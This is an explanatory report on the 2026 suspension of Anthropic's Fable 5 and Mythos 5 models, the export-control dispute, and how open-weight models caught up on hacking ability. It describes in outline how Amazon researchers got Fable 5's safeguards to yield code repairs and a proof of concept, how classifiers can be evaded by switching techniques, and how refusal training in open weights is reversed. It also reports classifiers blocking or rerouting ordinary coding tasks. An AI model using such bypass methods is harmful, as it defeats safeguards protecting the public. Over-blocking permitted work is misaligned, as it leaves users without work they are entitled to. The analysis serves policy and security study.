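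### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another source close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

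By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

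According to Anthropic, the government called at about 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei joined three calls with officials that day. Cai and Haslett (2026) write in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* that he thought it was all a misunderstanding and argued that a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a broad one. The officials disagreed. Their order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

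### Why a ban on foreign users cut off everyone

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

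Export controls can also apply inside the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered people such as a Canadian programmer in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers dispute whether sending someone a model's answers releases any technology, but Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, so ignoring the letter would have been very risky.

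Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time. Ordinary customers don't go through its verification programme, and many requests come from other companies' software. The only quick way to comply with the order was to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials meant the order to force a complete takedown.

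### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the report, appears to be the only outside expert who had read it by mid-June. She wrote that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but repaired the same code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

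Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the result as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The first statement should have mentioned this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the ability to write proofs of concept is what appeared to alarm the White House.

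A proof of concept is useful to both defenders and attackers. In the earlier example of a program that never checks the length of a user's name, a programmer who has added the check would test it by entering an overlong name. If the same name crashes the old version, the test also demonstrates the flaw. An attacker who had the test would still need to work out which extra characters make the program run commands, and then how to get from that machine to others. According to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks on their own.

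Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including its small budget model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it fits with what Moussouris read, since Amazon's researchers had tried Opus on the same code.

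So an attacker would have gained practically nothing from what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests, but might have gained something from the technique. Some of the flaws were already public and others were planted, and finding either kind is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would have done on a hard, undiscovered flaw in a large program. *The Once and Future Fable 3* makes the objection by comparing the jailbreak to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, where the escape is the worrying part.

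The same commentary proposes a test that could settle the matter. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group, not told where the flaw is, would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while another group would try with the two weaker models. If the first group does no better, the technique gives no uplift. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

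### The administration's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

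Sacks argued that a way of operating a cyberweapon is almost certain to be serious. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were below Mythos's level. This is a fair answer to the claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, since someone who gets past all of Fable's safeguards can use Mythos, which a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 does not allow. Anthropic had also spent two months warning people how dangerous such access to Mythos would be.

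Officials had to decide quickly, but a White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". It isn't clear what they had proof of. Officials claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Shutting Fable 5 down would have been easy to defend if that were true, but the article gives no evidence for it, and Moussouris, Stamos and Anthropic all describe something much narrower.

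The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday:

| | Administration's account | Account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down within 90 minutes |
| The reply | Amodei declined | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
| The evidence | Amazon's findings, checked with the NSA | No details on the first call, then only a verbal description |
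| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |

Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept the models up after the deadline and argued its case. Anthropic's complaint about missing details is only partly convincing, because it had already seen the report it believed had prompted the order. But nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to satisfy the government that afternoon was to withdraw the models. When Sacks says Amodei refused a fix, he may therefore be describing Amodei's refusal to shut the models down immediately.

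### Was the jailbreak the whole reason?

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different legal reason. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied partly on the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said of the decision at a congressional hearing in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

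Officials had been worried about that for weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

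A fear that foreign governments might get hold of the model would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since it was at least a reason to restrict foreign access to both models. The Fable jailbreak was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from its approved users, who already had the cyber safeguards lifted. The jailbreak probably prompted a decision that part of the government already wanted to make.

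Politics may have contributed too. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. But an unnamed source in *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that Anthropic made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Moussouris sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees, and her politics have no bearing on what the report contained.

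### Anthropic's case

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reasons for it. The company argued that it had never promised a model nobody could jailbreak, and that the report showed one of the narrow failures it had predicted at launch, with no harmful result. It wrote that recalling models over such failures would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

This is a persuasive objection to a general rule, since AISI had found a bypass for every system it had tested. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model online that Friday, because the company was judging the seriousness of a failure in its own product, and the officials on the phone had little way of checking that judgement in an afternoon.

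*The Once and Future Fable 3* calls the government's reasoning nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards. A voluntary pause would probably have been shorter and might have spared Mythos 5. It would also have set a precedent for companies to comply with emergency requests, which could matter a great deal when a later one is better founded. But officials who can get a product withdrawn with a phone call have little reason to check their evidence first. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

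### Amazon's part

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about potential security risks and that it doesn't share details. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company had been answering the administration's request for feedback, which makes it less of an informer than some headlines suggested.

Accounts of what Jassy said also vary. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs. According to *The Once and Future Fable 3*, the Financial Times reported that he discussed only the broader concerns. If Jassy did warn about the whole industry, it is odd that the government's response applied to only one company.

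Amazon seems unlikely to have intended sabotage, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models, and stood to lose from a shutdown. A responsible partner should test a new model's safeguards and pass on the results. The problem was how officials interpreted those results, and perhaps how Amazon presented them.

### The security executives' letter

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures by that evening and soon passed 100, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories included Moussouris and security staff from Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia and Sophos. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders and that no real risk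 justified it, since attackers could do similar work with other models, including Chinese ones.

The signatories' professional judgement deserves weight, especially on what defenders need. However, Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so they were relying on her and Anthropic for the facts of the jailbreak. The signatories also overstated their case by claiming in the letter that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That was reasonable for the behaviour Amazon reported but not for writing exploits in general, since Mythos 5 had succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Firefox test.

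Moussouris had seen export rules backfire before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She helped renegotiate the controls, which took years. This time she suggested protest T-shirts labelled as munitions, like those campaigners wore in the 1990s when the US restricted encryption exports.

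### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The first concession came on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for an attached list of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for everyone else.

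On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

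Anthropic's main technical change was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases was too vague to help an attacker. It also admitted that the classifier would interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and judged both favourably. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the protections Fable 5 had when the department restricted it. CAISI's favourable verdict therefore can't by itself explain why the new version was acceptable and the old one wasn't.

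Anthropic also promised that when a future model significantly advances the frontier in areas that matter to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help them test the model. The company will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. Researchers outside the government can report suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a channel Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive bug reports.

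These promises address the cause of the June dispute better than the classifier does. Amazon's finding reached the White House within days of the launch, before Anthropic and the government had agreed on what it meant. With earlier testing and an established contact, engineers are more likely to start by comparing results the next time there is such a finding. But testers with early access can't find every jailbreak before release, as AISI's progress against Fable 5 had already shown.

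### What the 99% figure covers

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts with one technique may do much worse against another. Anthropic knew exactly what Amazon's researchers had done and could train the classifier to recognise it, but a different technique may use kinds of requests that were not in the training data.

Attackers also choose their techniques, so the classifier's lowest block rate for any technique matters most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier blocks 99% of attempts with Amazon's technique and 60% of attempts with another. If 900 out of 1,000 attempts use Amazon's technique, the classifier blocks 951, or about 95%. Once attackers learn that Amazon's technique has stopped working, they switch to the other, and the classifier blocks only 600 of the next 1,000. The classifier is no worse than before, but the 95% average no longer applies because it was based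 on the earlier mix of techniques.

Anthropic limited the figure to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", so it does not cover the separate jailbreak that AISI's testers had been developing, which reached further into multi-step attacks. Anthropic's announcement also does not give the number of attempts or how much they varied.

The classifier's practical benefit is doubtful even against Amazon's technique, because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration unless its own safeguards stopped it. The classifier makes a real difference only if the technique would also have worked on harder problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve, and the published tests don't show whether it would.

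Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She had also predicted, correctly, that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Once Anthropic let customers use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get in June was allowed.

### No agreed threshold for acting

In June 2026, neither the companies nor the government had a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken offline. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what had come through the safeguards, which was very little, while the administration judged it by the capability of the model behind them, Mythos. Both considerations are reasonable, but they lead to opposite decisions when someone finds a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards.

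The administration's test is also hard to satisfy. According to press reports Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* points out that anyone who works closely with these models knows they can be hacked. The government eventually accepted a high blocking rate on a single technique and has not explained why that was enough. The severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards would give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools can do.

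The June order depended heavily on circumstances. In April, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview itself for about two weeks without needing a jailbreak, and the government did not order it offline. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The cases aren't equivalent, because the April access was limited to a handful of people in a private chat group rather than open to the general public. But those people had the full model, while Amazon's researchers had some repaired code and one demonstration.

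Kessler told Congress that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because letters of this kind don't require such a review. An executive order of 2 June had called for a formal process to assess models' cyber abilities, but agencies had not yet built it when Fable 5 came out.

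Without a threshold for what counts as a serious jailbreak, a cautious lab can end up worse off than a careless one. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding fell within Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin. Other models would find the same flaws when asked directly, so they had no block to bypass and there was no jailbreak to report. The more requests a lab blocks as a precaution, the more blocks there are to bypass, and an official who hears only that the model was "jailbroken" can't tell whether the bypass reached anything dangerous.

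## Does the restriction still matter when rival models catch up?

An attacker who can't get past Fable's safeguards may be able to use another company's model instead. Anthropic's restriction therefore protects people only while no easily available model can do similar work. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have "Mythos-class" models (about as capable as Mythos Preview) within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

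### How the forecast turned out

According to Anthropic, the first openly available model of this kind came early. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for the company on 29 September that "those models have now arrived". They had tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), which had published the weights by early September. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So about five months after Anthropic declared Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits roughly as well.

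Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a financial reason to warn people off open models. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, points this out but believes the company in this case. Tests by others mostly support the claim that GLM-5.3 is strong. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but behind the leading closed ones.

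Mythos Preview's abilities are no longer rare among closed models either. In April it was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. By August, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), four publicly released closed models had done so, and the best succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Some of the four may be Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in the spring. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published comparable results for GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4, so it is hard to say how the strongest closed models ranked in December.

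A closed rival model weakens Anthropic's restriction only if the rival's safeguards are easier to beat. GPT-6.2 may be as good at hacking as Mythos, but an attacker has to get past OpenAI's classifiers to use that ability. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests in July suggest that how hard safeguards are to beat varies a lot between companies.

The forecast was therefore right about missing safeguards but too cautious about the date. OpenAI and Z.ai have such models, and a few other companies plausibly do, so it is less clear whether "many" companies have them.

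A model that matches Mythos Preview can also still trail the frontier, which kept advancing. In July AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any command. The leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Restricting the newest model can therefore still keep some capabilities from attackers, even after they have a good substitute for the previous one.

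### Why open weights are a separate problem

Z.ai can't recall downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 or screen the requests people send them. The only safeguards built into the weights are trained refusals, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

Attackers may need only simple techniques to get past a rival model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used such techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. AISI's testers got similar results with two earlier open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this hardly slowed the testers down.

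Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attack on the simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also made the least progress, but a criminal who attacks thousands of badly defended companies may still prefer a weak model that costs about a dollar per attempt.

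*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the model's weights. This resembles Project Glasswing, but two weeks is barely enough time to find flaws and far too little to get them patched.

Defenders benefit from open models too, especially those whom the labs' verification programmes exclude. They can run an open model on their own machines without sending a customer's code to anyone, and no company or government can take it away from them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model host Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases also quoted in the article, replied that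 a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has many people who know how to run these models, while most hospitals have none.

### How far behind are open models?

For each open-weight model he studied in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several other major open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind.

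By 3 December the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Headlines with different numbers may therefore describe the same situation.

Most estimates of the gap in hacking ability alone are longer. In July AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that test one skill, but trailed by nearly seven months on long simulated attacks. CAISI also put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based that estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so it's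 hard to tell from these estimates whether the gap is still closing.

How far a model appears to lag can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it equally better at new problems. Real targets are new problems, so the private figure may better indicate what an attacker can do.

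Vetted defenders can have a longer head start than the public lag suggests if the lab gives them the model early. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, but Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April without a public release, so none of these estimates exactly measures their lead.

The lead also matters more against some attackers than others. According to mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in the hands of an amateur, but adds far less for a state that employs hundreds of hackers, because they can do the steps the weaker model can't. Such a state can also train an open model further. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, a former security lead at Meta, discusses how states will turn models like GLM and Kimi into expensive cyberweapons this way. Restricting Fable probably most hinders people with some skill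 and little money, who are numerous but individually less dangerous.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove the skill

Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself worse at hacking, since anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without a filter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

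According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws kept rising during post-training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

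| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra post-training had added 57.2 percentage points, and the removal took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make up much of the difference by trying more often, because nobody limits how often someone can run a model they have downloaded. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, though, and the removal may have put some permanently out of reach.

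Moonshot's test is probably much easier than ExploitBench, since Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. The 81% therefore doesn't mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks as well as Mythos. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative, because they took the same test.

It suggests that hacking skill comes largely from being good at programming. Moonshot had not set out to train a model for hacking, and most of the ability remained after it removed the security material. To reduce the ability further, Moonshot would probably have had to remove material that teaches the model to understand large programs, and it had an obvious reason to keep that material, which also makes the model better at coding. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

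Removal has one advantage over a filter, which is that a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model lacks. But removal also takes the skill away from defenders, even those who could pass an identity check. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model on security material, which takes less work if the underlying coding ability is intact. For a lab that keeps its model on its own servers, it makes more sense to keep the skill and block access to it, because the lab can lift the block for a hospital's security team. For a lab that publishes weights, removal may be the only measure that lasts at all, though by Moonshot's numbers it doesn't achieve much.

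Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro adds little to what already exists. It told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By its account, K3.1 Pro is behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. But those models come with classifiers and monitoring, so an unguarded model at the same level would give attackers something new. Moonshot's rule also sets no fixed limit, so as closed labs release better models, it permits more dangerous open ones.

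The comparison with DeepSeek is a better argument, because attackers could already download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher. It's also discouraging. If Moonshot had cut its model's score to 40%, attackers could have used DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot would have given up a useful skill for little benefit. A rule that applied to all Chinese developers might solve this. In October, China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but they were still a draft open for comment.

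### Distillation

A rival without the restricted model's weights can still shorten the lead through distillation, which means training its own model on the restricted model's answers. The original lab may have spent months having its model attempt difficult programming jobs until it found methods that work. The answers contain those methods, so a rival that trains on them can skip some of the expensive trial and error.

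Anthropic said in June that it had identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It warned that distilling Fable 5, which means training other models on its answers, could spread near-frontier abilities to models without proper safeguards. When such an attempt triggers Fable's fallback, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival gets that model's answers to train on. OpenAI has also reported disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. It's difficult to judge how much distillation helps rivals catch up, because Anthropic gave no estimate of how many months it saves and stopping it protects Anthropic's sales as well as the public.

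The blocks on hacking may have the useful side effect of limiting what rival models can learn about it from Fable. Fable's answers contain many examples of good programming but few working exploits, because the classifiers stop Fable from writing them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench, 32% against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. That score would fit a model trained mostly on answers that left out exploits.

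Any such protection seems temporary. Within three months Moonshot had raised its model's score on the company's own exploit test from 33% to 81%, even after removing the security material. If hacking skill comes from programming skill, a rival that distils only the programming skill gets much of what it needs and can develop the rest itself.

### How much is a head start worth?

The value of a lead depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws on the first day and that defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every three months. If the lead lasts *L* months and it takes *h* months to patch half of what remains, the share still open when attackers get a similar model is:

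share open = (1/2)^(*L*/*h*)

With *h* = 3, 400 of the 1,000 flaws (40%) are still open after a lead of four months and 160 (16%) after eight. With no lead, attackers could have tried all 1,000.

Changing the speed of patching changes the result just as much:

| Time to patch half of what remains | Open after a 4-month lead | Open after an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 16% | 2% |
| 3 months | 40% | 16% |
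| 6 months | 63% | 40% |
| 12 months | 79% | 63% |

Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters, so patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. A four-month lead with *h* = 1.5 leaves as many flaws open as an eight-month lead with *h* = 3. This is encouraging, because a lab has little control over when a competitor catches up, but it can pay for engineers to review and fix code.

Maintainers of open-source software have patched flaws more slowly than in the example. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May, at most about 40% had a known patch by early November, which corresponds to an *h* of at least seven months. At that rate, a four-month lead would leave roughly two thirds of the flaws unpatched. False alarms among the reports make patching look somewhat slower than it was, and companies that own their code have probably patched faster.

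The formula leaves out flaws the model missed and new ones that programmers add every day. It also counts a flaw as closed as soon as a patch exists, which is too early. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

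Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers more than users for a few days or weeks. A head start lets defenders write patches, but the public benefits only when people install them. jyn also regards deployment as the remaining hard part. Many of the most important machines, in factories and hospitals, get updates slowly or never.

### What attackers have actually done

If restrictions were preventing serious harm, one might expect attacks to rise once an unrestricted equivalent came out. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert sees this as an argument against banning open models. It is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, victims often discover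 a break-in long after it happened, and investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two companies that have documented attackers using AI. CrowdStrike described attackers using AI agents to help write implants (malicious programs that stay on a victim's machine) and the systems that control them. Google described AI-written scripts made on the spot for a single job. Neither use requires a model as capable as Mythos. Saxe worries that attackers will next be able to find new flaws privately with an open model, and argues that the debate should move beyond denying them access to frontier models.

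Official bodies have so far said more about what the models can do than about how criminals have used them. None appears to have published a count of attacks in 2026 that depended on a Mythos-class model. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI, which is sensible advice but doesn't document any attacks.

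Even a good count of attacks couldn't show by itself that withholding Mythos Preview reduced misuse. If attacks stay flat through 2027, supporters of the restriction could say that defenders used the head start to patch the flaws that mattered, while sceptics could say that the model was never as useful to criminals as Anthropic feared and that selling it in April would have done no harm. If attacks rise sharply, supporters could say that the restriction delayed them, and sceptics could say that it failed.

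Comparing programs would be more informative than a total. Researchers could count how often, after GLM-5.3 came out, attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in software that Glasswing partners had scanned with Mythos and in similar software that nobody had. If attackers exploited the scanned software clearly less often, the head start probably prevented some attacks. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the most important software first, and attackers also prefer important targets. Partners would also have to disclose what they scanned and when, which many have not done.

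## What does the restriction cost people who code with the model?

Programmers whose requests never trigger the classifiers lose almost nothing, because Fable performs about as well as Mythos for them. When a request triggers a classifier, an older model takes over in the middle of the job, and its work may be worse in ways that take a while to notice.

Losing Fable 5 matters more to developers with long, complex jobs than to those making small fixes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on an index of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic said at the launch that Fable's lead grows as tasks get longer and more complex. It cited the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code, a job that would have taken a team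 more than two months.

### How often Fable hands over to Opus

Anthropic said at launch that under 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes sessions where the request really was dangerous, and it covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt harmless coding. Some people mistake it for a false-positive rate, and a practitioner described it that way to SecurityBrief.

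Outside testers ran into the safeguards more often than that. The Batch collected these results for Fable 5 in June:

| Test | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks done with software tools) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
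| ProgramBench (coding) | 100% of tasks |

These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's, because benchmarks contain far more hard science than most people's daily work. Most of the fallbacks on the Artificial Analysis index were on science questions. ProgramBench is the worst case for programmers, since Fable 5 completed none of it alone, but even there the loss was moderate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%.

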